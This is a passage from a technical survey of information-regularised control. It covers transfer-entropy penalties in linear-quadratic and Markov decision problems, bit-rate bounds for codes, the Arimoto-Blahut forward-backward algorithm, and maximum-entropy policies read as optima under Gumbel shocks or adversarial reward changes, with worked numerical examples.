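The gain is −1.618 in every row. The last column is for a controller that observes the state exactly and adds enough independent noise to its classical action to reach the same expected cost. It uses only slightly more information than the information-minimising controller, but the policies differ because the information-minimising controller has a memory and its departures from the classical action are correlated over time.

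The required information grows without limit as K falls towards 2.118, and approaches 1 bit per step as K rises. One bit per step is the least that can keep a state under control if it doubles at each step. For a general linear system, this minimum is the sum of log₂|λ| over the eigenvalues λ of A with absolute value at least 1. Nair and Evans had already found the same limit for stabilising a system over a digital link.

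### Why the problem is a semidefinite program

With several state variables, the designer also has to decide which of them to measure and how precisely. Here P is a matrix, and the information per step is

½ log₂ det(APAᵀ + W) − ½ log₂ det P,

where W is the covariance of the system's noise. Expected cost is linear in P, but a difference of two log-determinants is awkward to minimise. Tanaka and colleagues introduced a second matrix, Π, no larger than (P⁻¹ + AᵀW⁻¹A)⁻¹. (It is unrelated to the Π in Ito and Kashima's formula.) The information then becomes −½ log₂ det Π plus a constant, which is convex, and the limit on Π becomes a requirement that a certain matrix, linear in P and Π, has no negative eigenvalues. Another such requirement is P ≤ APAᵀ + W, since a measurement cannot make the estimate worse. Constraints of this kind define a semidefinite program, for which efficient solvers exist.

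They solved an example with an unstable system of four state variables. In their units, a target of 33 needed 6.133 bits per step and a sensor with three outputs. A target of 40 needed 3.266 bits and two outputs, and a target of 80 needed 1.602 bits and one output. The minimum for stability was 1.169 bits. As the target loosens, the optimal sensor measures less precisely and also stops measuring some combinations of the variables altogether.

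### How many bits real codes need

Directed information is an average and can be any positive number, whereas a radio link carries whole bits. Tanaka, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Rate of Prefix-free Codes in LQG Control Systems*, compared it with the expected length of real binary codewords. They considered prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each one ends. If R(K) is the lowest average number of bits per step that meets the target and DI(K) is the least directed information, then

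DI(K) ≤ R(K) < DI(K) + 0.754r + 1,

where r is the number of outputs of the optimal sensor. The lower bound holds because the actions cannot contain more information about the state than the codewords do, and the average length of a prefix-free code is at least its entropy.

To prove the upper bound, they built a code from a quantiser, a device that rounds a number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ. The encoder and decoder share a stream of random numbers called a dither. At each step:

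1. The encoder takes the difference between the actual measurement and the one the filter predicted, because this has less entropy than the measurement itself.
2. It adds the dither, rounds the result and sends a codeword for the rounded value.
3. The decoder subtracts the dither and updates the filter.

The dither makes the rounding error uniform and independent of the measurement, with variance Δ²/12. The designer chooses Δ so that this variance equals that of the optimal sensor's noise. The error is not Gaussian, but its mean and variance match those of the sensor noise, and a quadratic cost depends only on these. The digital controller therefore meets the same target as the ideal one. In the doubling example with K = 5, Δ is 2.45 and the average rate is guaranteed to be below 3.09 bits per step, compared with a lower bound of 1.34.

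One bit of the gap allows for whole-number codeword lengths. The other 0.754 bits per output come from using a simple quantiser instead of ideal Gaussian noise. A gap of 1.754 bits is large compared with a minimum of 1.34 bits, but it does not grow as the target approaches V*, where the minimum goes to infinity.

Earlier schemes generally had to adapt the code to the changing distribution of the rounded values. In *Time-invariant Prefix Coding for LQG Control*, Cuvelier, Tanaka and Heath (2022) proved that this distribution converges and that one fixed code designed for its limit is enough. The average codeword length is then at most 1.254n + 1 bits above the minimum directed information, where n is the number of state variables. This bound holds for the long-run average of almost every individual run as well as in expectation. They also note that the original proof of the lower bound had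 an error in the case of shared dither, which later proofs corrected.

### What the coincidence depends on

Both results require that a departure of a given size from the classical action add the same amount to the expected cost in every state and in both directions. Quadratic costs and linear dynamics ensure this, so the average action and the spread around it can be chosen separately.

Other costs mix the two. Suppose an action u cannot be negative and costs u. The lowest-cost action is 0, but the soft-optimal policy is an exponential distribution with mean τ, so the average action changes with the temperature. In a finite MDP, even the most likely action can fail to minimize cost. Let one action lead to a state with a single option that costs 1, and another to a state with two options that each cost 1.2. At τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy takes the second action 62% of the time, because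 the later choice adds entropy. Always taking the more likely action would therefore give the higher-cost policy.

An extra constraint can also change the gain in a linear system. Ito and Kashima worried that the added noise would make the policy unsuitable for safety-critical systems, so they then fixed the distribution of the final state. In the one-step system, let the initial state have variance 1, let only the action have a cost, and require the final state to have variance 1 too. As τ goes to zero, the best gain approaches 0, since doing nothing meets the requirement. At τ = 1 it is −0.382, because the controller has to shrink the state so that noise of variance 0.618 brings the final variance back to 1. *Maximum Entropy Density Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Quadratic Cost* (Ito and Kashima, 2023) extended the solution to include costs on the state before the final step.

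A prior over actions has a similar effect. Enami and Kashima (2025), in *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. With a prior of mean 0 and variance σ², the penalty equals the usual entropy term plus τu²/(2σ²) and a constant. The policy's mean is therefore the classical action for a problem with a higher action cost. In the one-step system with τ = σ² = 1, the gain changes from −½ to −⅓. It approaches −½ again only as the prior becomes uniform.

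Enami and Kashima also optimise the prior, which turns the penalty into the mutual information between the current state and action. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) shows that the optimal policy can be random and depend on the state at some temperatures, but be deterministic and ignore the state at others. In the one-step system, when the initial state has mean 0 and variance 1, the best policy at τ = 0.1 is −0.4x plus noise of variance 0.04. From τ = 0.5 upwards, the best action is always 0. Raising the temperature first adds randomness and then removes it, unlike in entropy maximisation.

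The gain of −0.4 is consistent with the result of Tanaka and colleagues, whose gain never changes. For a single step, the two penalties are the same and so are the policies. Someone who sees only the action would estimate the state as x̂ = −2u, so the action is −½x̂, with the classical gain. The average response to the actual state is weaker because the estimate is, on average, closer to zero than the state. In the information problem, the response to the estimate therefore stays the same at every target, whereas in the entropy problem the response to the state itself does.

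Outside the linear-quadratic setting, the link between directed information and bit rates survives better than the gain does. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, proved that for general systems, including nonlinear ones, the lowest bit rate over T steps lies between F and

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/T,

where F is the least directed information per step. For a scalar linear system this is weaker than the earlier bound, with a gap of at least 3.77 bits over a long horizon instead of about 1.75. Its advantage is that the proof does not need to separate estimation from control.

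The general result gives no simple recipe for the controller. Finding F is still a convex problem if the policy can depend on the whole history, but the number of histories grows so fast that Atay and colleagues computed their examples over only four steps. In these examples, a system whose next state depends on the square of the current one generally needed more information than a linear system at the same cost. Restricting the problem to finitely many states doesn't restore the classical structure either. In *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) found that this version is nonconvex and that its optimal policies are generally random and depend on past actions.

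## 2017 to 2022: Markov decision processes with a charge on transfer entropy

Tanaka and colleagues proposed a formulation for finite MDPs, later cited by Kumar, that adds a penalty on transfer entropy to the expected cost. An action reveals something about the state only if the controller takes it more often in some states than others, so the information cost of an action depends on the whole policy. This makes it harder to handle than an ordinary cost.

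### What the controller pays for

With x for states and u for actions, transfer entropy of degree (m, n) is

TE(m, n) = Σₜ I(xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ ; uₜ | uₜ₋ₙ, …, uₜ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the current action carries about the current state and the m states before it, given the previous n actions. The sum of these terms is directed information when m and n both reach back to the first step, and it reduces to the mutual information between the current state and action, summed over all steps, when both are zero.

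Over T steps, the controller minimises

J + τ TE(m, n),

where J includes any cost attached to the final state and τ is the price of one nat of information.

A policy may use the whole history of states and actions, but it needs only the current state and the last n actions. Any policy's rule for a step can be replaced by one that uses only those quantities and, given them, chooses each action with the same probability as before. This preserves the expected cost of the step and the joint distribution of the next state and the last n actions. It cannot increase the information, because the original action carried at least as much information about the recent states together as about the current one alone, and under the new rule the earlier states add nothing. Repeating the replacement from the last step back to the first gives a policy of the simpler form, so the value of m does not affect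 the solution.

If a given policy uses only the last n actions, letting the observer know more of the past can lower the charge but never raise it. The minimum for a small n is therefore an upper bound on the minimum with directed information, which is usually too hard to compute.

### A reference that follows the policy

Write q for the policy and ν for the average of q over the states, given the last n actions. The transfer entropy is then the expected sum of ln(q/ν). If some other distribution r replaces ν, the sum rises by the expected KL divergence of ν from r. The controller can therefore minimise

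E[ Σₜ ( cₜ + τ ln(q/r) ) ]

over both the policy q and the reference r, and the best reference for any policy is its own average behaviour.

Program C is the same problem with the reference r held fixed. If r is uniform over k actions, the objective becomes J − τH + τT ln k, and the soft-optimal policy minimises it. KL control also fixes a reference in advance. Tanaka and colleagues consider it an advantage that their formulation needs no fixed reference, but letting the reference vary also makes the problem hard.

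Suppose a single decision has state 0 with probability 0.8 and state 1 with probability 0.2, and an action has cost 0 if it matches the state and cost 1 otherwise. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy matches the state with probability 0.731, so its expected cost is 0.269, and it uses 0.072 nats of information. A controller that can also adjust the reference does better by always choosing 0, which has an expected cost of 0.2 and uses no information. The optimal reference removes the randomness that the uniform reference encourages.

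### Five equations and two passes

The optimality conditions are simplest at τ = 1; for any other price, divide every cost by τ. Let y be the list of the last n actions, and y′ the same list after adding the new action and dropping the oldest. Any locally optimal policy satisfies

1. μₜ₊₁(x′, y′) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) qₜ(u | x, y) μₜ(x, y), summed over x and the action that drops out of the list,
2. νₜ(u | y) = Σₓ qₜ(u | x, y) μₜ(x | y),
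3. ρₜ(x, y, u) = cₜ(x, u) − Σ P(x′ | x, u) ln φₜ₊₁(x′, y′), summed over x′,
4. φₜ(x, y) = Σᵤ νₜ(u | y) exp(−ρₜ(x, y, u)),
5. qₜ(u | x, y) = νₜ(u | y) exp(−ρₜ(x, y, u)) / φₜ(x, y).

Here μ is the probability of each combination of state and recent actions. The last three equations are the soft Bellman equation again, with −ln φ as the free energy, ρ in the role of Q, and ν as the weights on the actions. After the last step, φ is exp(−final cost).

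Equations 1 and 2 run forward in time and require the policy. Equations 3 to 5 run backward and require ν. The forward-backward Arimoto-Blahut algorithm alternates between them:

- It starts from a policy that gives every action a positive probability.
- The forward pass applies this policy from the first step to the last, and records how likely each state is and how often the controller takes each action on average.
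- The backward pass holds those averages fixed and computes the best policy for them, from the last step to the first.
- The new policy goes into the next forward pass, and so on until the changes are negligible.

Arimoto and Blahut devised the one-step version for problems in communication theory. In the single decision above, the first backward pass from a uniform reference gives the soft-optimal policy, which chooses action 0 with an average probability of 0.639. That probability rises to 0.741 and 0.811 in the next two rounds and tends to 1.

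Each pass minimises the objective over one of the two blocks of unknowns while holding the other fixed, so the objective never increases. Tanaka and colleagues prove that every limit point of the algorithm satisfies the five equations. Because there are only two blocks, a convergence theorem applies that does not require each partial minimum to be unique. Standard theorems do require this, and the condition fails here because the policy is arbitrary in states the process never reaches. At one point in the proof, they call the limit a local minimiser, which is too strong because the limit in their own example below is a saddle point. They did not study how fast the algorithm converges.

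One round takes O(T|X|²|U|ⁿ⁺¹) operations, where T is the horizon, |X| is the number of states, |U| is the number of actions, and n is the number of past actions remembered. The number of operations grows linearly with the horizon, but with five actions, remembering one more past action multiplies it by five.

The starting policy must include every action because an action with zero average probability keeps zero probability in every later round. Enami and Kashima found the same behaviour in their linear version, where a reference that starts with no spread in some direction never gains any.

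### An example with two minima

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-step problem that has two states and two actions. The initial state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A step incurs a cost of 1 when the action differs from the state, and the next state equals the action taken. The weight on transfer entropy is 1, and n = 0.

| Policy | Expected cost | Information (nats) | Total |
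|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the state | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Copy it with probability 0.731 | 0.538 | 0.222 | 0.760 |
| Always take action 0, or always action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Copying the state never produces a mismatch but uses ln 2 nats of information at each step. Always taking action 0 produces a mismatch half the time at the first step and never afterwards, because it has moved the system to state 0. Always taking action 1 works equally well. These two policies are the local minima, and here they are also the global minima.

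The policy in the middle row treats the two states symmetrically and also satisfies the five equations, but it is a saddle point. Changing how reliably it copies, in either direction, raises the total, while tilting it towards either action lowers it. If the algorithm starts from an exactly symmetric policy, it stops at the saddle. If the starting policy slightly favours one action, the tilt near the saddle grows by about 24% per round, and the algorithm ends at one of the constant policies.

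There are two minima because steering the system towards either state in advance makes the second state more predictable, which lowers the total for the second step. The minimum total for that step is zero if the second state is certain, and 0.380 if it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Occupancy measures do not make this problem convex, although they did so for entropy maximisation. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether the controller always takes action 0 or always takes action 1. The expected cost of the mixture is still 0.5, but at the second step the state and the action are random and always agree, so their mutual information is ln 2 nats for an observer who does not see the coin. The total is therefore 1.193, compared with 0.5 for either policy alone. In general, mutual information is convex in the policy for a fixed state distribution but concave in the state distribution for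 a fixed policy, and a controller changes both.

This also means that some cost targets have no matching value of τ. When τ is low, the best policy copies the state with high probability, and its expected cost rises gradually with τ. At τ ≈ 0.410, that policy has an expected cost of 0.161 and uses 0.827 nats, for a total of 0.5, the same as a constant policy. Above this value the constant policies are better, so the expected cost jumps to 0.5. A designer can still look for the policy that meets a target of 0.3 with the least information, but no value of τ makes that policy optimal. Local minima do not cover the whole range between 0.161 and 0.5 either, because the symmetric policy remains a local minimum only up to τ ≈ 0.567, where its expected cost is 0.293.

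Setting n = 1 removes the difficulty. The controller then remembers its last action and can infer the current state from it, so the second action reveals nothing new. Only the first step uses information, so copying uses ln 2 nats instead of 2 ln 2. At τ = 1, the unique best policy copies the initial state with probability 0.731 and then repeats its action, for an expected cost of 0.269 and a total of 0.380. As τ goes from zero to infinity, the expected cost takes every value between 0 and 0.5.

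### When the solution is also cost-optimal

As τ goes to zero, the charge vanishes and the problem becomes program A. When τ is positive, the two problems can still have a common solution, but by equation 5 this requires that some fixed list of actions, chosen before the process starts, attains V*.

If such a list exists, following it uses no information, so no policy can have a lower total at any price. For the converse, suppose a policy solves the problem at a positive price and is also cost-optimal. By equation 5, given the recent actions, any action it might take in one state has a positive probability in every other state where the controller might be. A cost-optimal policy only takes cost-minimising actions, so each of these actions must be cost-minimising in all of those states. The controller could then pick one of them for each step in advance and still attain V*.

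This condition is easier to meet than the corresponding one for maximum entropy. If a machine has one setting that is strictly the best in every state, the optimal controller under a transfer-entropy charge always uses that setting, however heavily transfer entropy is weighted, while the soft-optimal policy sometimes uses worse ones. The condition fails in the two-step example because V* is 0 and every fixed list of actions has a cost of at least 0.5.

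### A maze with two routes

In the main experiment of Tanaka and colleagues, Alice walks through a maze whose layout she does not know. Bob, who knows the layout, tells her at each step to go north, east, south or west, or to rest. Observing her position is costly for Bob. If no wall blocks the way, she moves as told with probability 0.8. She also has a 0.05 chance of drifting in each open direction, and otherwise she stays where she is. Each step outside the goal costs 1, and ending outside it costs 10,000.

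One route is short but passes several dead ends, so Bob needs to know fairly precisely where Alice is. The other is longer but simpler, so he only needs to know roughly where she is.

| Price τ | Horizon T | Degree (m, n) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | (0, 0) | longer |
| 1 | 55 | (0, 0) | shorter |
| 10 | 45 | (0, 0) | changed, apparently to the shorter |
| 10 | 55 | (0, 1) | shorter |

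When information has a weight of 10, one nat counts as much as ten extra steps, so the longer route is worthwhile. Reducing the weight to 1 makes the shorter route better, and Bob uses more information in total. Tanaka and colleagues note that earlier experiments with a similar penalty on information had given consistent results.

In the run with ten fewer steps, the longer route presumably carries too much risk of the 10,000 penalty, so the value of saving information depends on the deadline as well as the charge per unit of information. In the last run, the charge leaves out whatever the previous instruction already reveals. Someone who has just heard "east" can often guess that the next instruction is also "east", so following a corridor incurs a smaller charge than it does with n = 0. Choosing n for computational convenience may therefore change the route. The algorithm guarantees only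 a stationary point, so these runs do not prove that each route was the best for its settings.

### Data rates

Suppose a sensor sees the state and sends one of 2^Rₜ codewords to a distant controller at step t, and let R be the sum of the Rₜ. Tanaka and colleagues prove that

R ln 2 ≥ directed information from states to actions.

The reasoning is the same as for the lower bound on prefix-free codes, except that the upper bound on the codewords' entropy is the logarithm of their number instead of their average length.

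Limiting the memory of the sensor or the controller raises the bound. If the sensor encodes only the last m + 1 states and the controller uses only the current codeword and its last n actions, R ln 2 must be at least TE(m, n). In the two-step example, a controller with no memory needs one bit at each step to copy the state, or 2 ln 2 nats in all. If it stores its last action, one bit in total is enough, because that action determines the current state.

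In both cases a simple code attains the bound. When Tanaka and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether codes can generally come close, except in linear-Gaussian systems. Atay and colleagues later proved a general upper bound, but their proof relies on random numbers shared by the sensor and controller, which let the controller reproduce any noisy policy from the codewords. The proof does not give a practical code, and the upper bound is loose when little information is needed. For exact copying over two steps, directed information is half a bit per step, which the simple code achieves, while the upper bound is about 4.96 bits. The upper bound is more useful when the information is large, because the ratio of the attainable rate to directed information approaches 1.

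### An engine that runs on information

A penalty on information also has a physical interpretation. In the Szilard engine, a thought experiment, a single gas molecule moves around a box at temperature T₀. In Tanaka and colleagues' version, the controller observes the molecule at each step, then either does nothing or inserts a barrier in the middle of the box and moves it left or right at a constant speed. It removes the barrier at the end of the step. If the molecule pushes the barrier in the direction the barrier is moving, the controller gains work, which counts as a negative cost.

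A controller that always knew the molecule's position could keep gaining work from a single source of heat, in apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics. A generalised form of the law accounts for the information. When the engine's free energy is the same at the end as at the start,

expected work put in + k T₀ × directed information ≥ 0,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The engine can therefore deliver at most kT₀ of work per nat. For one bit at room temperature, that is the same 2.9 zeptojoules as in Landauer's calculation for erasing a bit.

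The left-hand side is the controller's objective at τ = kT₀. Doing nothing is optimal at this value of τ, because it gives a total of zero and the law rules out anything lower. Finding how much work a moving barrier can extract from a given amount of information requires either fixing one of the two terms and optimising the other, or setting τ below kT₀. Tanaka and colleagues suggested their algorithm for this but did not model a particular engine.

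*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives limits on the performance of continuous-time systems for a given rate of information. Transfer entropy with the full history is usually very hard to compute in continuous time, so the paper uses the information that each control update gives about the current state alone. The two quantities are equal when past updates do not help to predict the next one. Under the same condition, transfer entropy in an MDP is the same for n = 0 and unlimited n. When the update depends only on the controller's own state, the limits also apply to the energy that feedback control uses.

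### Limited attention over the long run

Economists had a similar idea earlier in Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, in which people minimise expected cost but can take in only a limited amount of information. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn, 2015) applied this theory to MDPs that run forever. The controller has no memory, so it acts only on its latest observation. It minimises the long-run average cost subject to a limit R on the mutual information between the state and that observation.

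The controller chooses both what to observe and how to respond. If the set of possible observations is fixed, optimizing the two together is a nonconvex problem, even for a single decision. Shafieepoorfard and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the controller choose the set as well. The observation can then be a recommended action, and the controller only has to choose a random rule from states to actions, where the actions convey at most R nats of information about the state.

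They describe the resulting problem as convex, which is correct once the long-run distribution of states is fixed. They analyse it that way, but the search over distributions remains. Always being in state 0 and taking action 0 uses no information, and neither does always being in state 1 and taking action 1, but an equal mixture of the two uses ln 2 nats. This is the long-run version of the obstacle in the two-step example.

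For a fixed distribution π over states, they derive an information-constrained Bellman equation. Unlike the ordinary equation, which holds in each state, it holds only on average over π, because the information limit R applies to all states together. Its solution has the same form as equation 5, with average behaviour as the weights. One must also check that the resulting rule keeps the states distributed according to π. As R goes to infinity, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

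A finite limit R on information can still allow the cost-optimal policy. Once R reaches a critical value, a deterministic policy that minimises cost satisfies the limit, and raising R further does not reduce the cost. In a finite MDP, the critical value is at most ln |U|, because an action cannot reveal more information than that. If the objective instead includes a penalty for each nat, any positive penalty leads to some extra cost in exchange for using less information, unless a fixed sequence of actions is already optimal.

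In *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) also considered an infinite horizon but used directed information between whole trajectories. They derived a Bellman-type recursion for the information and combined it with the recursion for value.

### Memory, convexity and later algorithms

He, Charalambous and Stavrou (2025), in *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints*, minimise directed information subject to a separate limit on the expected cost of each step. They criticise the earlier formulation for being nonconvex, and its algorithm for being computationally demanding and hard to bring even to a local optimum. They attribute the nonconvexity to including both the information term and the cost in the objective, and they reverse the roles of objective and constraint.

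The problem that Atay and colleagues studied is convex because its policies can use the whole history, not because of that reversal. With a multiplier on each limit, their objective is again information plus weighted cost. Either formulation here is also convex when its policies can use the whole history. In the two-step example, n = 1 already covers the whole past, which is why the second minimum disappeared.

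With full memory, he and colleagues summarise the past by a belief, the probabilities that someone who saw only the actions would assign to the states. The belief varies continuously, so they solve the problem on a grid of beliefs over a short horizon and then improve the policy as the process runs. They prove that this improvement step never makes the policy worse. In a binary example with 100 steps, they planned only five steps ahead, which they estimate cuts the preparatory computation to a twentieth. The resulting policy used less information than the one from their previous method on the same grid, but took more computation while running. The example kept only the last action in memory, so the convexity that comes with full memory is not guaranteed.

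*Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bharadwaj, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2018) penalizes the use of information from only some of the state variables. For example, a Mars rover can read its own sensors without penalty, but a scouting helicopter has to transmit what it sees of the terrain ahead. The rover must complete its mission with at least a given probability while using as little of the helicopter's information as possible. The paper solves this problem with a penalty on information and a modified forward-backward algorithm.

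In *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Molloy and Nair, 2021), the controller sees only noisy observations and is penalised for the joint entropy of its observations and actions, which is the average number of bits needed to store them. Unlike a charge on transfer entropy, this penalises random actions even if they ignore the state. Molloy and Nair prove that some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one, which lets them use standard POMDP solvers. The paper also penalises uncertainty about the states, so that the stored record remains useful for working out what happened.

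In *Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs*, Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou (2026) reverse both the goal and the direction of the information. Their controller maximises the directed information from its actions to the observations, subject to a limit on average cost, so that it can send messages through the system while controlling it. The optimal policies are random, as in program B, and depend on a belief about the state and a probability distribution over such beliefs.

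For linear systems, *Mutual Information Optimal Density Control of Linear Systems and Generalized Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) combines an adjustable reference with a required distribution for the final state. One use is privacy, because the mutual information between state and action measures how much the current action reveals about the state to an eavesdropper who sees that action and knows the system and the policy. A uniform reference would not serve this purpose, because it rewards randomness whether or not the randomness hides the state.

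## 1987 to 2022: maximum-entropy policies as expected-cost optima of a changed problem

The soft-optimal policy's expected cost is generally above V*, but the policy minimises expected cost in certain other problems with the same actions but different costs. In one, economists added random shocks that the decision-maker sees before acting to the costs. In another, reinforcement learning researchers let an opponent change the costs.

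### Shocks that only the decision-maker sees

Suppose two actions cost Q₁ and Q₂. Just before the choice, random shocks ε₁ and ε₂ change these costs to Q₁ − ε₁ and Q₂ − ε₂. The decision-maker sees both shocks and takes the action with the lower resulting cost. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, so each is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

To find how often the decision-maker takes action 1, replace each shock with u = exp(−ε/τ), which exceeds y with probability exp(−y). Action 1 is cheaper when Q₁ + τ ln u₁ < Q₂ + τ ln u₂, or

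u₂ > k u₁, where k = exp(−(Q₂ − Q₁)/τ).

For a given u₁, this happens with probability exp(−k u₁). Averaging over u₁, whose density is exp(−u₁), means integrating exp(−(1 + k)u₁) from zero to infinity, so

P(action 1) = 1/(1 + k) = exp(−Q₁/τ) / [exp(−Q₁/τ) + exp(−Q₂/τ)].

These are the soft-optimal probabilities, and the same result holds for any number of actions. The decision-maker's policy is nevertheless deterministic in an MDP whose state includes the shocks, and it looks random only to someone who cannot see them.

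On the last step of Mahajan's example, with p = 1 and τ = 1, the controller at position 1 makes the wasteful push when the shock to pushing exceeds the other action's shock by more than 1, which again has probability 0.269. If the shocks average zero, the one on the chosen action still averages 0.582, because the controller chooses after seeing them. The entropy bonus τH has this same value, so it equals the average amount by which the shocks reduce cost when the controller sees them before choosing. If there are no shocks in reality, this reduction doesn't occur, and the controller's expected cost is 0.269 higher than necessary.

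With several steps, the shocks must be independent across steps, and the decision-maker must see each step's shocks only on reaching that step. Backward induction then gives the soft Bellman equation. econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* adds that the equivalence holds for policy entropy but not, in general, for path entropy.

The economist John Rust used a model of this kind in 1987 to explain when Harold Zurcher replaced the engines of a fleet of buses. The shocks represent whatever Zurcher knew about a bus that was missing from Rust's records. The Gumbel distribution is used for convenience, and normally distributed shocks with the same standard deviation would change the probability that the controller above pushes from 0.269 to 0.291.

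### Which frameworks contain which

Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, credit Ermon and colleagues (2015) with noticing the equivalence for finite horizons, and extend it to infinite ones. They call two models equivalent if, after a fixed adjustment to the rewards, both have the same value function and share an optimal policy for every reward function.

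By this definition, MDPs with an entropy bonus are equivalent to MDPs with Gumbel shocks. Both belong to the larger family of MDPs with shocks from any known distribution. When there are at least three actions, that family is strictly smaller than the family of MDPs with any concave bonus on the action probabilities. Mai and Jaillet also place ordinary MDPs inside the entropy family, which is correct only if the temperature is allowed to be zero.

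To match every concave bonus, they let the distribution of the shocks vary within a set. If the shocks are known only to average zero and have standard deviations σ(a), for example, the bonus is the sum of σ(a)√(π(a)(1 − π(a))). They take this equivalence as a sign that policies with such a bonus are robust. But their model uses the distribution in the set that most favours the decision-maker, so it represents optimism about the shocks. They set aside the pessimistic version as harder to solve.

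Models that restrict the action probabilities in each state, for instance by requiring a minimum entropy, do not fit into this order. For a fixed reward function, every model with a strictly concave bonus has a constrained counterpart with the same optimal policy, but the limits in the constraints depend on the rewards. Programs B and C are related in the same way, where changing the costs changes which target K corresponds to a given τ.

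### An opponent who changes the costs

Now let an opponent choose a distribution q over the actions and add τ ln q(a) to the cost of each action. If the decision-maker takes action a with probability p(a), the expected cost becomes

Σ p(a) [ c(a) + τ ln q(a) ] = J − τH − τ KL(p ‖ q).

The opponent wants this to be as large as possible and so sets q = p, which makes the divergence zero. Therefore

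J − τH = max over q of E[ c(A) + τ ln q(A) ].

The same holds over several steps if the opponent chooses a separate q for every state and time. Program C therefore minimises expected cost against an opponent who penalises predictable actions.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this opponent only ever lowers costs, and lowers them least for the likeliest actions. Adding τ ln n to the cost of each of n actions leaves the best policy the same and gives a more natural picture. The surcharge is then τ ln(n q(a)), which is positive for actions that are likelier than under a uniform choice and negative for the others. With two actions that cost 0 and 1, and τ = 1:

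| Policy | Original expected cost | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the cheap action | 0 | 0.693 |
| Soft-optimal (0.731, 0.269) | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against the soft-optimal policy, the opponent raises the cheap action's cost from 0 to 0.380 and lowers the other's from 1 to 0.380.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a general result of this kind for any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. The optimal policy for such an objective also maximises ordinary expected reward when the worst-case reward replaces the original one.

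Every policy has the same expected cost in the changed problem, so the soft-optimal policy is only one of many optima. For costs over a finite horizon, and leaving out the constant τ ln n, the worst-case cost of an action is Fₜ(s) − E[Fₜ₊₁(next state)], where F is the free energy. The expected total of these costs along a run is the free energy at the start, whatever the policy. In the single-decision example, both actions cost 0.380, so always taking the action with the lower original cost is also optimal. The soft-optimal policy is special because the opponent can respond. If the decision-maker switched to always taking the action with the lower original cost, the opponent would raise that action's cost to 0.693.

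In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) use this indifference to check whether a policy is optimal. In one of their grid worlds, an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square beside the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent has no reason to prefer either move.

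### How far the opponent can go

Let δ(a) be the change in the cost of action a. With the uniform distribution as the reference, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the opponent may choose any changes for which

(1/n) Σ exp(δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

in each state. For any such changes, the policy's expected cost is at most its worst-case value, which is 0.380 for the soft-optimal policy in the example.

The budget depends on τ. No single cost can rise by as much as τ ln n, which for two actions is 0.693 at τ = 1 and 0.069 at τ = 0.1. In program B the target K determines τ, so moving K towards V* lowers τ and shrinks the set of cost errors that the guarantee covers.

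A rise in one action's cost must also come with a fall in another's. This excludes what may be the most common error, in which one action costs more than the model assumes and the rest of the model is right. Suppose the lower-cost action really costs 0.2. The soft-optimal policy then has an expected cost of 0.415, above the guaranteed 0.380, while always taking the lower-cost action costs 0.2.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, earlier proved a version without the reference distribution. Their opponent must keep log Σ exp(δ(a)/τ), averaged over the states that the policy visits, within a limit. The theorem uses a positive limit, but the worst case equals the entropy objective exactly only when the limit is zero. A positive limit shifts the worst case by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

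If the limit applies in every state, the sum of exp(δ(a)/τ) can be at most 1, so every change must reduce the cost, and the set excludes the original costs. Eysenbach and Levine also found, to their surprise, that raising the temperature shrinks the set. Brekelmans and colleagues include the reference distribution and reach the opposite conclusion. The two results concern the same policies and are consistent, because the guarantees differ. Without the reference distribution, the guaranteed cost is J − τH, which becomes harder to achieve as τ rises. Including it loosens the guarantee by τ ln n per step, and the guarantee then covers more cost functions as τ rises.

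Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to changes in the reward function on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and the entropy method both earned high rewards under the original reward function, but only the entropy method did well under the worst-case one. This test is close to circular because the worst-case reward is r − ln π, whose average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, and the entropy method trains on nearly that quantity.

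Another of their experiments is more informative, because the set of possible rewards did not come from the entropy formula. They drew five random reward functions for a choice among five actions and looked for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the five functions. Their method searches for a single reward function whose entropy objective never exceeds that worst case, then solves the entropy problem for it. Over ten such problems, the method averaged 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 0.60 for a uniform policy and 0.56 for a policy based on each action's lowest reward. The method depended on the search for a suitable reward function, so maximising entropy with the original rewards would not have been enough.

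### When the transitions are wrong

A policy that is robust to changes in the costs may not be robust to changes in the dynamics. An error in the transition probabilities can send the process to a very costly state, and the resulting loss can be far larger than τ ln n.

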